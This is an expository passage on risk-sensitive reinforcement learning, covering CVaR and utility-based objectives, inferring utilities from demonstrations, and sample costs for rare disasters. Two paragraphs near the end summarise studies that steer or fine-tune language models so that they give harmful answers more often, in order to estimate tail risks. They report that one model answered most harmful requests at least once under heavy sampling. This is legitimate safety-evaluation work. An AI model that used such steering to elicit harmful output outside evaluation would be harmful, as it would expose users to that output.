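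An agent can use a learned return distribution to pick, in every state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. Implicit quantile networks (Dabney et al., 2018) can choose actions this way, as can distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), a method for continuous actions such as steering angles. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that the 2018 work did not examine the theoretical properties of the resulting policies.

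The rule does not optimize the CVaR of the whole run. In the coin example, it makes the agent play safe after a 0, which lowers that CVaR from 2.5 to 2.

It does not optimize nested CVaR either. In the earlier example, a coin toss leads either to a certain 0 or to a gamble with a rare loss of 10. The worst half of all runs averages −1, but the nested value is 0. If the agent can accept a sure loss of 0.5 instead, an agent following the rule accepts it, while an agent with the nested objective tosses the coin.

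According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), Lim and Malik showed both failures with counterexamples in 2022. They also proposed a repair in which the agent tracks its past reward and uses it to choose actions. The best CVaR policy is a fixed point of their method, meaning that the method keeps this policy once it finds it, but how the method behaves from other starting points is generally unknown. One reason for doubt is that its network still predicts returns from the state alone, although past reward affects the agent's future actions and therefore its returns.

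### Adding past reward to the distribution

Ávila Pires and colleagues make both the policy and the predicted distribution depend on past reward. Their record, the stock c, is past reward in units of current reward, rescaled in the same way as before. It changes to

c′ = (c + r)/γ

after each reward r. After t steps, the stock plus the discounted return still to come equals the starting stock plus the total return, multiplied by 1/γ^t. An agent that controls the first sum therefore also controls the second.

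Their version of value iteration stores a return distribution for every pair of state and stock. In each round it picks the action for which stock plus return scores best under the objective, and stores the distribution that results. The guarantees rest on three conditions:

- *Indifference to mixtures*: if one plan scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it still does when chance picks the state and stock. This is the independence property applied to many branches at once.
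- *Indifference to the discount*: if one return distribution scores at least as well as another, it still does after multiplying all returns by γ.
- *Lipschitz continuity*: the score changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions.

The first two conditions ensure that a better plan for later steps never lowers the score at the current one. They are enough over a finite horizon. If either fails, an agent can know the best possible return distributions, choose the action that looks best at every step, and still follow a suboptimal policy. The third condition extends the result to discounted runs without a fixed end, where the error in the objective shrinks in proportion to Lγ^n after n rounds.

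Every expected utility satisfies the first condition. The second requires that multiplying the return by γ multiplies U(x) − U(0) by a factor that doesn't depend on x. Exponential utility fails this condition, and the square root satisfies it but is too steep near 0 to be Lipschitz. A Lipschitz utility that satisfies both conditions for every γ must consist of two straight lines that meet at 0. The starting stock eases this restriction because it can move the meeting point to any target return. Bäuerle and Rieder's augmented state, which records the accumulated discount separately, allows more utilities, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that it makes the second condition unnecessary.

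CVaR fails the first condition, but the shortfall below a threshold η satisfies all three. The agent therefore minimizes the expected value of this shortfall, starting from a stock of −η, and searches over η as before. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that only expected utilities satisfy both the first and third conditions. Over a finite horizon, where the third condition is unnecessary, their method can also handle some other objectives. One such objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise.

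### How a threshold utility fails

A threshold utility under discounting shows what can go wrong when the utility function isn't continuous. Suppose the utility is 1 if the return is above 0, and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait and receive nothing. Taking the reward after n steps gives a return of γ^n, which is always above 0, so no finite delay lowers the utility.

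Value iteration can fail even when it starts from the correct return distribution. Taking the reward now and taking it one step later can have equal value. If the algorithm breaks this tie in favour of waiting, the resulting policy waits at every step. The agent therefore never takes the reward and its utility is 0, while the calculated value remains 1 in every iteration.

Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary or whether weaker continuity would be enough. They also leave open whether a best return distribution always exists in the discounted case when all three conditions hold, and how to extend the theory to problems with constraints.

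### Tests in small grids and Pong

To test the theory with a neural network, Ávila Pires and colleagues built the agent DηN (Deep η-Networks). It extends QR-DQN, which learns quantiles of the return from images. DηN also feeds the stock into the network and chooses the action with the highest average utility of stock plus return.

The first tests used four-by-four grids. In one, the agent had to produce a requested return by combining visits to a cell worth 2 and a cell worth −1, with γ = 0.997. Over 30 training runs, its average return was 6.95 when the request was 7, 3.00 when it was 3, and −7.87 when it was −8. The same trained network handled every request because only the starting stock changed.

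In the CVaR test, one exit gave a certain reward of 1. Another gave a reward of 3 but was surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 with probability one half. At low α the agent mostly took the safe exit, and at higher α it took the risky one more often. Sometimes it reached neither, because it chose actions at random when the network estimated a shortfall of zero for all of them. The division by γ then made its negative stock more negative at every step, until no future reward could reach the threshold.

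Another grid test shows how a heavy penalty magnifies small prediction errors. The agent had to finish quickly without letting its total reward fall below a set minimum, and the objective multiplied any shortfall by 50. With a minimum of 0, five steps were enough, and the agent took 5.9 on average. Raising the multiplier to 500 should hardly have changed the best policy, but the average rose to 12.1 steps as the agent collected reward it did not need. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the extra steps to small overestimates of the shortfall.

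In the video game Pong, the agent had to reach a requested score difference instead of the highest one. The table gives averages over 12 training runs.

| Requested discounted return | Average achieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

The researchers shortened the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because after 25 seconds a point changes the discounted return by only 0.32. They also replaced the stocks in the recorded data with random ones, which is valid because the stock does not affect how the game evolves. Without this replacement, they could not reproduce the results. They suspect the agent missed the target of 4 because it had too little data from runs with high scores. The Pong test shows that a network can control its return in a larger problem, but the test did not involve CVaR or rare losses.

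### Learning from the worst runs alone

Policy-gradient methods skip the predicted distribution. A network outputs a probability for each action, and after every batch of runs the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the objective. For CVaR, Tamar and colleagues derived the standard estimate of the best direction in 2015. For a batch of N runs with returns G_i, it is

(1/(αN)) · Σ (G_i − v) · ∇ ln P(actions in run i),

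where v is the α-quantile of the batch and the sum covers only runs with returns of v or less. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in the weights that makes those actions more likely. Since G_i − v is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely. At α = 0.05, a batch of 400 runs contributes only 20 to the update.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this does harm beyond wasting data. In their maze, the agent loses 1 per step, up to 32, and earns 16 at the goal. The short route passes a post where a guard demands a random payment in 20% of runs, averaging 32. In the worst 5% of runs on this route, the payment averages about 76, so the long route has the better CVaR.

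During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of these runs was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the goal in all of the worst runs, and each of them returned −32. Every G_i − v in the formula was then zero, so the policy did not change. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

They prove that such a deadlock is unlikely to break by chance. If a quarter of all runs tie for the lowest return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the share of tied runs varies less from batch to batch.

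Their remedy starts with α = 1 and lowers it gradually, so that the agent learns from successful runs first. On its own, this led the agent to the short route. They therefore added a sampler that generates difficult conditions, such as high payments, more often and corrects the update for the changed frequencies. With both parts, the agent learned the long route. In a driving game where the car ahead braked hard with probability 0.002 per decision, the method cut the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by 28% and avoided the rare collisions of the risk-neutral agent. The sampler requires some control over the environment, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not in real traffic.

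### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but count any return above a cap C as C. They prove that maximizing the average capped return gives the best CVaR policy if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. This works because the capped return equals C minus the shortfall below C, so C serves as the threshold η. At each step, the agent receives the increase in the capped total as its reward, and the network takes the past reward as an input.

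Since the right cap is unknown beforehand, the algorithm gradually moves it towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns. The proof does not show that this search succeeds, and it can get stuck. In the coin example with α = 0.45 and a cap of 2, playing safe after a 0 is best. The α-quantile of the resulting returns is also 2, so the cap does not move. The agent ends with a CVaR of 2, although gambling after a 0 and playing safe after a 4 would give 2.22.

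In a harder version of the guarded maze, where the agent loses 1 point per step with no limit on the total loss, all six training runs with return capping found the long route. A comparison method that applied PPO, a modern policy-gradient algorithm, to the worst episodes found it in two of six runs, and the standard method found it in none. The results depended on the lowest value the cap could take. In the mazes, the agent took the short route when this minimum was set to the theoretically correct cap, but a much lower minimum worked. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, finding a good minimum required first training a risk-neutral agent for an additional 400,000 steps.

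Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of all quantiles up to level α. They combine the standard estimate with a second one that uses every run and is based on the recursion for value at risk. In their tests, each batch had 20 runs, so the standard estimate used only two at α = 0.1. The combined method learned the safe route in a maze, while return capping failed in some of the ten training runs even with the correct cap. In Lunar Lander, where landing on the right added random noise to the score, only the combined method almost always landed on the left.

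They do not prove that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. Its policies also depend only on the current state, which rules out the best CVaR policy in problems such as the coin example. In both articles' experiments, the dangerous choice is easy to recognize because its cost varies on every visit or on at least a fifth of visits. Neither article tests an event as rare as the hard braking in the driving game.

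Checking the CVaR of a finished policy also takes many runs. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs needed when parts of the process can be sampled separately. The method uses a small pilot sample to estimate how strongly the uncertainty in each part affects the CVaR, then takes the remaining samples mainly from the parts with the largest effect. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy approaches that of the best fixed allocation. If the pilot sample misses a disaster, the method may direct samples away from the part where it occurs, so the paper also gives a more cautious version that keeps sampling the parts the policy visits often.

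### Exponential utility with function approximation

Exponential utility avoids the search for a threshold but is harder to estimate from samples. The agent has to estimate −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βV(s′))], where V(s′) is the value of the next state, and it observes only one next state at a time. Applying this formula to a single sample returns V(s′) itself, so averaging the results gives the ordinary mean and the risk aversion disappears. The exponentials can also become too large or too small for the computer to represent.

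Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, avoid the exponentials with a learned model q̂ of the transitions. They use the nested objective with a fixed β. In terms of a positive β for risk aversion, the opposite of their sign, they replace the certainty equivalent of the next value by

E_q̂[V(s′)] + (1/β) · KL(q̂‖q),

where q is the true distribution of the next state. This is the opponent's formula from the discussion of model errors, without the search for the worst q̂. Neural networks can represent q̂, but V is a weighted sum of fixed features, which allows a proof of convergence. A second component changes all the policy's weights at once in a random direction, compares the estimated values on both sides, and moves towards the better one.

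The replacement equals the certainty equivalent only if q̂ is the opponent's worst-case distribution. Training, however, fits q̂ to the observed transitions, so q̂ approaches q and the first term becomes the ordinary mean. The second term should then approach zero, but the algorithm estimates it by the average of −ln q̂(s′), which approaches the entropy of the transition, a measure of its unpredictability. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge and bound both errors. The entropy is a deduction in their scaled units, but it becomes a bonus of γ/β times the entropy when converted to reward for a risk-averse agent. With β = 0.01, a transition decided by a fair coin earns a bonus of almost 70, regardless of the size of the rewards involved. Even with an accurate model, the bonus therefore encourages the agent to seek unpredictable transitions that it should be cautious about.

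This makes the experiments hard to interpret. In a grid with a cliff, the risk-averse agent stayed furthest from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 15.45 for the risk-neutral agent and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices, and a bonus for that randomness could also lengthen the path. However, an older form of Q-learning for exponential utility, which has no such bonus, also took longer paths when risk-averse, which counts against that explanation. In a simulation of an adult with diabetes, the risk-averse agent kept blood sugar stable, while a risk-neutral agent drove it down to fatal levels.

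In the third experiment, agents traded ten large American stocks and a fund for the rest of the market. The researchers trained them on data from 2013 to 2019, chose β on 2020 and tested on 2021 to 2023. The chosen risk-averse agent gained 22%, with a largest fall of 23.1%. DSAC with CVaR gained 47%, with a largest fall of 19.1%, although it has no guarantee for the CVaR of the run. For two other settings, the article reports gains of 46% and 24% but negative average returns relative to risk. These results cannot both be true of the same period, so the figures need checking.

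The article offers a practical way to choose β. One first trains a risk-neutral policy, measures the mean μ and variance σ² of its return, and sets β = ρ|μ|/σ² with ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, the approximate variance penalty, βσ²/2, is half of |μ|. One then checks whether skewness and heavy tails add much to this penalty.

Predicting the return distribution is another way to avoid the numerical problem. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) studies networks that learn to offset financial risks, a task for which exponential utility is the usual objective. If a network predicts the possible returns z_i of an action, the gradient of the entropic risk measure is the average of the gradients of the z_i, with weights proportional to e^(−βz_i). A single network, trained without reference to any attitude to risk, therefore works for every β. The weights are the altered probabilities that the opponent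 would choose. The largest weights always fall on the lowest returns, so the result depends most on the part of the distribution where the network had the fewest training examples.

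## Inferring a utility function from demonstrations

The methods so far assume the utility function U is known, but few people could write down their own. A designer can instead observe a person's choices under risk and infer which utility functions would explain those choices.

### Inferring utilities and inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a 2000 article by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for an artificial agent. Most methods assume that the demonstrator maximizes the expected return, so they attribute any caution to the rewards. If a driver avoids a bridge because of a small risk of ice, the driver appears to dislike the bridge itself, and an agent with the inferred rewards would avoid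 it in summer too.

Rewards are also ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data from one environment can distinguish them. For example, one can assign a number Ψ(s) to every state and add Ψ(s) minus the expected Ψ of the next state to each reward. Over a run, these additions cancel on average except for the starting state's Ψ, so the best policy stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a demonstrator who randomizes in a certain way, this is the only ambiguity apart from the rewards of actions the demonstrator never takes.

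Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study the case where the rewards (such as sums of money) are known and only U is unknown. They assume that the demonstrator follows the policy with the highest average U(G). Each reward is between 0 and 1, and they fix U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H because adding a constant to U or doubling it changes no choice. The problem would be harder if the rewards were unknown too, because doubling every reward and replacing U(x) with U(x/2), for example, leaves behaviour unchanged.

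In this model, people's choices can depend on what they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people who have earned nothing to take a sure €50 over a gamble on €150 or nothing, but to gamble once they have €1,000. Earlier models of inverse reinforcement learning could not represent this because they assumed Markov policies. The new model also implies that choices reveal the shape of U only when outcomes are random, since with deterministic outcomes the largest return is the best choice under any increasing U.

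### What one demonstration reveals

Suppose a person plays safe after a 0 and gambles after a 4 in the coin example. If both choices are optimal, then

U(2) ≥ ½U(0) + ½U(5)

U(6) ≤ ½U(4) + ½U(9).

Every increasing function that satisfies both inequalities could be the demonstrator's utility function. Lazzati and Metelli call these functions the feasible set. They prove that, in general, it contains exactly the utility functions that make the demonstrator's action optimal at every combination of state, step and past reward that the demonstrator reaches.

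The square root belongs to the set because the demonstrated policy is optimal for it. A piecewise linear function with slope 1 up to a return of 2 and slope ½ above it also belongs. For this function, the two sides are 2 and 1.75 in the first inequality, and 4 and 4.25 in the second. The demonstration rules out every convex function, including the straight line. The only exponential utility it leaves has β ≈ 0.164, for which both choices are ties.

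The two remaining candidates can lead to different choices in a new problem. Suppose the gamble's prize falls from 5 to 4.2, and the agent already has 4. The two-line function is straight in this range, so an agent using it gambles for the higher mean of 2.1. An agent using the square root plays safe, because the safe option has an expected utility of 2.449 and the gamble 2.432. The demonstration also gives no information about returns outside its range, so a designer worried about a loss of 1,000 would have to guess its utility.

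Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can make an inferred utility unreliable for predicting choices in a new environment, imitating the person, or judging how much the person would value another policy. In their imitation example, a person chooses a sure return of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One feasible utility function assigns 0.1 to a return of 0.5 and 1.11 to a return of 1, which makes the options equally good. Another assigns 1.099 and 1.1, which makes the gamble far worse. If the second function is the true one, an agent that learned the first could take the gamble and lose 1.0 of the 1.099 expected utility available.

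### What several environments add

Each new environment adds inequalities that the utility function must satisfy. Watching the same person choose with the prize of 4.2 would rule out either the square root or the two-line function.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal choices in all possible environments determine U completely. Their proof uses the standard gamble, an established method for measuring utility. The person chooses between a sure return x and a lottery that gives a high return with probability q and a low one otherwise. At the value of q where the two are equally good,

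U(x) = q · U(high) + (1 − q) · U(low),

which gives U(x) if the other two utilities are known. In their construction, both lottery outcomes share the reward of the first step, so a lottery cannot range all the way from 0 to H. They therefore solve three such equations together to find U(1), and then measure all other utilities from there.

The theorem requires unlimited environments and a person who reveals every tie, but a good approximation requires much less. If U(low) is 0, each choice shows whether U(x) lies above or below q · U(high). By picking q to halve the remaining range each time, a designer can find U(x) to within 0.1% of U(high) in ten choices, provided the person never makes a mistake. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) also designs additional environments to reduce the ambiguity, but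 describes the demonstrator's risk attitude by CVaR.

### Two algorithms and their data needs

With finite data, the demonstrator may look slightly suboptimal even under the true U. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define the incompatibility of a candidate U with the behaviour as the highest expected utility achievable under U minus the expected utility of the demonstrated policy. In the coin example, the square root has an incompatibility of 0. The straight line has an incompatibility of 0.25, because always gambling returns 4.5 on average and the demonstrated policy returns 4.25.

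The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a given candidate utility function. It estimates the demonstrated policy's expected utility from the observed returns. To find the best achievable expected utility, it estimates the transition probabilities with a simulator and plans on the augmented state, with past rewards rounded to a grid. It accepts the candidate if the incompatibilities in N environments add up to at most a chosen tolerance Δ. With high probability, it correctly classifies every candidate whose true total differs from Δ by more than ε.

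Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, testing one candidate utility function requires N²H²/ε² demonstrated runs per environment and N²SAH⁴/ε² simulator samples. Testing all utility functions with slope up to κ accurately at once requires N⁴H⁴κ²/ε⁴ runs per environment and N²S²AH⁵/ε² samples. For one environment with H = 5, κ = 10 and ε = 0.5, this increases the number of demonstrated runs from about 100 to about a million, more than any person could provide.

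The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a single compatible utility function. It computes the best policy for its current U and compares that policy's returns with the demonstrated ones. It then raises U at returns that are more common in the demonstrations and lowers it at returns that are less common. After each change, it replaces U with the nearest increasing function whose slope is at most κ.

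In the coin example, the search can start from a linear utility function, under which always gambling is the best policy. That policy returns 0, 4, 5 or 9 with equal probability, while the person gets 2 with probability 1/2, and 4 and 9 with probability 1/4 each. With a step size of 1, the first update raises U(2) to 2.5 and lowers U(5) to 4.75, after which both inequalities hold.

After about N⁴H⁴κ²/ε⁴ updates, the average of the utility functions produced along the way has a total incompatibility of at most ε, but it may still be far from the person's true utility function. In Lazzati and Metelli's tests on one participant, different starting functions led to different results. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit faced the same ambiguity in 2001 when they inferred utilities from decision trees. They started with a prior over utility functions and updated it with the data.

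### A test with 15 participants

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would act in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player chooses one of three actions. The first keeps the player at the current level and pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. The second pays double but has a 20% chance of dropping the player one level, except at the lowest. The third pays nothing but has a one in three chance of moving the player up. The participants knew all the rules and stated their choice for 33 combinations of level, step and past earnings.

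Ten of the 15 participants changed their action depending on past earnings in at least one situation, which a Markov policy cannot do. The researchers then filled in the missing combinations from the nearest answers and simulated each participant's policy 10,000 times. The table shows how far each policy fell short of the best policy under four utility functions, as a share of the best achievable utility.

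| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| From each participant's own standard gambles | 22% |
| Straight line | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

The researchers conclude that a square-root utility function describes the participants better than the linear one that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes. However, their measure is the percentage by which a participant's plan falls short of the best plan's utility, and flatter functions make that percentage smaller. If the best plan returned a sure 100 and a participant's plan a sure 72, the shortfall would be 28% with the linear function but only 15% with the square root. Most of the difference could therefore arise even if the participants were not risk-averse.

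The standard gambles, in which participants compared sure amounts with a chance of €5,000, measured the same people's utilities separately from the game. If the model and both sets of answers were accurate, these utilities should have explained the game choices almost perfectly, but the average shortfall was 22%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their attitude toward a single gamble to five linked steps, and that the square root may fit this game by accident. One participant had a shortfall of 2% under the standard-gamble utility and 25% under the square root, which contradicts their statement that the square root explained choices better than every participant's own utility function.

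### Earlier and later approaches

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the demonstrator as a Q-learning agent that passes its learning errors through a utility function, as in the work of Shen and colleagues. Their main utility function is based on prospect theory, with a few parameters that set the curvature for gains and losses and the extra weight on losses. They assume the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always. Their algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions as likely as possible.

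In a grid world, the algorithm learned from 10,000 runs of a simulated agent with separate utility curves for gains and losses. Its action probabilities differed from the agent's by an average total variation distance of 0.015 when it fitted a utility function of the right form, and 0.054 when it fitted an exponential. Both fits reproduced the agent's most likely path, so matching that path did not show that the utility function had the right form. The error in the policy fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of runs. A second test used real prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company, but simulated passengers.

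This approach cannot represent the behaviour in the coin example, because the action probabilities depend only on the current state.

Lazzati and Metelli's follow-up, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), looks for a policy whose return distribution is close to the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance, without identifying U. A small distance also keeps the expected returns and the CVaRs close. When rewards are deterministic, a policy that uses the state, the step and the past reward can always match the distribution exactly. But in the coin example, every memoryless policy, even a randomized one, is at a distance of 1.25 from the demonstrated returns.

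The RS-BC algorithm counts how often the demonstrator took each action at each combination of state, step and rounded past reward. A second algorithm, RS-KT, also uses known transition probabilities and needs far fewer demonstrations. The resulting policy imitates the demonstrator in the original environment but does not predict what the demonstrator would do in a different one, whereas an accurate utility function could.

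In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer a probability distribution for each unknown reward instead of a single number. They look for rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. Every increasing utility function would then rank the expert at least as high as the learner, so the comparison does not require a particular U. But they train the learner with a risk measure fixed in advance, usually CVaR at α = 0.05, so the method does not infer the expert's attitude to risk.

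### Mistakes and distorted probabilities

The main objection to inferring U is that people's choices may not maximize any expected utility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the model may omit things the expert cared about. Some of the ten participants whose actions varied with past earnings may simply have answered inconsistently.

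A tolerance Δ allows for some mistakes, but it also admits more wrong utility functions. Ratliff and Mazumdar's model of random choices represents error more explicitly, but it assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Repeating questions would help, since random slips should vary between repetitions while a real preference should mostly persist.

Repetition does not remove systematic distortions, such as those that cumulative prospect theory describes with its weighting functions. In an example from *Humanline* (2025), a person treats a 20% chance of the top prize as 30%, and a 60% chance of a moderate prize as 50%.

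Ignoring these weights can badly distort the inferred utility. A person whose true utility for money is linear but who weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's estimates would value a 5% chance of €5,000 at about €660 and a 50% chance at about €2,100. On a scale where €5,000 has a utility of 1, standard gambles would give €660 a utility of 0.05, when the true value is 0.13, and €2,100 a utility of 0.5, when the true value is 0.42. The person would appear to seek risk with small sums and avoid it with large ones.

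A designer can test for probability weighting by dividing the probabilities by ten. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and is indifferent between a sure €2,100 and a 50% chance of €5,000 must also be indifferent between a 10% chance of €2,100 and a 5% chance of €5,000, whatever the shape of U. The person in the example values the 10% chance of €2,100 at about €390 and the 5% chance of €5,000 at about €660. If people's answers show this pattern, the designer can estimate the weighting functions together with U, but this requires asking more questions.

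The designer must then decide whether the agent should copy the weights. If the weights are errors, the agent should use U with the true probabilities. If the person stands by the choices after seeing that they conflict, expected utility is the wrong objective, and a rank-dependent one would fit better. Observed choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the designer can show the person the conflicting choices and ask which, if any, they would change.

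## How much weight each objective gives a rare disaster

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that returns 9.8 and a risky one that normally returns 10 but, with probability 1 in 10,000, also causes a loss of 1,000, making the return −990. The possible loss lowers the risky action's expected return by only 0.1, to 9.9, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes the risk. Other objectives deduct anything from 0 to 1,000 for the same possible loss.

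### One choice under seven objectives

If p is the probability of the disaster, the risky action is worth:

- **Expected return:** 10 − 1,000p
- **VaR:** 10 if p ≤ α, otherwise −990
- **CVaR:** 10 − 1,000p/α if p ≤ α, otherwise −990
- **Entropic risk:** 10 − (1/β) · ln(1 + p(e^(1,000β) − 1))
- **Worst case:** −990 for any p above 0

Computing entropic value at risk (EVaR) requires a search over β. The table gives the values for p = 1/10,000. Its third column compares how much each objective deducts for the disaster with the 0.1 that the expected return deducts.

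| Objective | Value of risky action | Relative deduction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 0 | Risky |
| Expected return | 9.9 | 1 | Risky |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 9.83 | 1.7 | Risky |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 8 | 20 | Safe |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −106 | 1,164 | Safe |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | −388 | 3,982 | Safe |
| Worst case | −990 | 10,000 | Safe |

Choosing safety lowers the return by 0.2, so the agent chooses it when the relative deduction exceeds 2. With CVaR, that means any α below 0.5, and with entropic risk, any β above about 0.00126. With VaR, the agent chooses safety only when α is below 1 in 10,000, where the VaR of the risky option drops abruptly from 10 to −990.

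The same α expresses very different degrees of caution in CVaR and EVaR. At α = 5%, the opponent in CVaR can make the disaster 20 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.2%, while the opponent in EVaR can raise it to about 40%. EVaR favours the safe action at any α below 0.99996.

Entropic risk is the most sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss doubles to 2,000, CVaR's deduction doubles to 4, but the deduction under entropic risk with β = 0.01 rises from 116 to 1,079. A designer who underestimates the largest possible loss can therefore end up with a far more cautious agent than intended.

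A concave utility function does not guarantee caution either. Suppose the agent starts with 1,000, so the disaster leaves it with 10. If it maximizes the average square root of its final total, it values the risky action the same as a sure gain of 9.82 and takes it. That value falls to 9.53 if the agent maximizes the average logarithm instead, and it then refuses the action.

The result also depends on whether the objective covers one decision or many. Over 1,000 independent decisions, always taking the risk leads to at least one disaster with probability 9.5%. VaR at 5% is then 9,000, compared with 9,800 for always playing safe, so maximising VaR now means choosing safety. CVaR of the total is about 8,903, or 8.9 per decision compared with 8 for a single decision, because the good outcomes of other decisions partly offset a disaster. Nested CVaR remains at 8 per decision. Under static CVaR,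 an agent whose run is already certain to end in the worst 5% would take the risk, for the same reason that it gambles after bad luck in the coin example.

### Reacting to rarer events takes more data

These values assume that the agent knows p. By the 3/p rule, a learner needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once. If it has not seen a disaster and relies only on observed frequencies, every objective, including the worst case, gives the risky action a value of 10.

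The next table shows how small p must be for taking the risk to be optimal under each objective, and how many trials without a disaster would establish with 95% confidence that p is that small.

| Objective | Accepts the risk if p is below | Disaster-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Expected return | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 1 in 8,600 | 26,000 |
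| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 1 in 11 million | 33 million |
| Worst case | Never, unless p = 0 | No number is enough |

With too little data, a learner's choice depends more on whether it has happened to see a disaster than on its objective. After 1,000 trials, about 90% of learners have seen no disaster and take the risk under every objective. The rest have seen at least one, so they estimate p at 1 in 1,000 or more and choose safety under every objective except VaR. Even those maximising expected return choose safety, though they would take the risk if they knew the true p.

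The estimates also become less precise as α falls. With 30,000 trials, the typical error in CVaR is about 1.2 at α = 0.05 and 58 at α = 0.001. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, algorithms that adjust their sample size to the variance need more samples to optimize CVaR as α falls.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) prove in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* that estimates of entropic risk are also too optimistic on average. In the example with β = 0.01, learners with 10,000 trials each would value the risky action at about −81 on average, when the true value is −106. About 37% of them would see no disaster and value it at 10. In the paper's simulated insurance problem, strongly risk-averse insurers set premiums too low even with 500 past losses to learn from. Resampling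 the recorded losses does not fully correct the bias, because it cannot produce a loss larger than any on record. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution with a separate component for the tail and use data simulated from it to estimate the correction.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling, which Greenberg and colleagues used in training, produces rare events more often and gives each one less weight. Suppose the disaster requires four independent faults in the same run, each with probability 0.1. A simulator that raises each probability to 0.5 produces a disaster in one run out of 16. This makes each fault five times as likely, so each disaster gets a weight of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Estimating the disaster's probability p to within 10% then takes about 1,500 runs, instead of a million ordinary ones.

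The correction requires the true probability of each fault. Importance sampling can estimate how known probabilities combine, but not how often a component fails in the real world.

Language models suit the method because they calculate the probability of every word they produce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the answers by their probability under the original model. With 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needs, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Their tests with 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% of them at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers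 per request.

These estimates apply to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They also used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and its judgments can be wrong.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended the range of estimation to events with a probability of one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training. But with 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 16. The events were simple, such as a particular word fragment appearing, because the researchers needed to calculate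 their true probabilities for comparison.

The main danger is that the sampler misses some of the ways an event can happen. If a disaster has two equally likely causes and the sampler produces only one, the estimate converges to half the true probability. The sampled weights can still look stable, so the error can't be detected from the data.

A simulator can also create situations that nobody has recorded. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, describes a model that generates camera and laser-scanner data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Training on such scenes can teach a driving program how to respond if the scenes are realistic. The designer still has to supply the probabilities that CVaR or entropic risk would need, because training on generated scenes does not show how often such events occur.

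### Extrapolating from smaller losses

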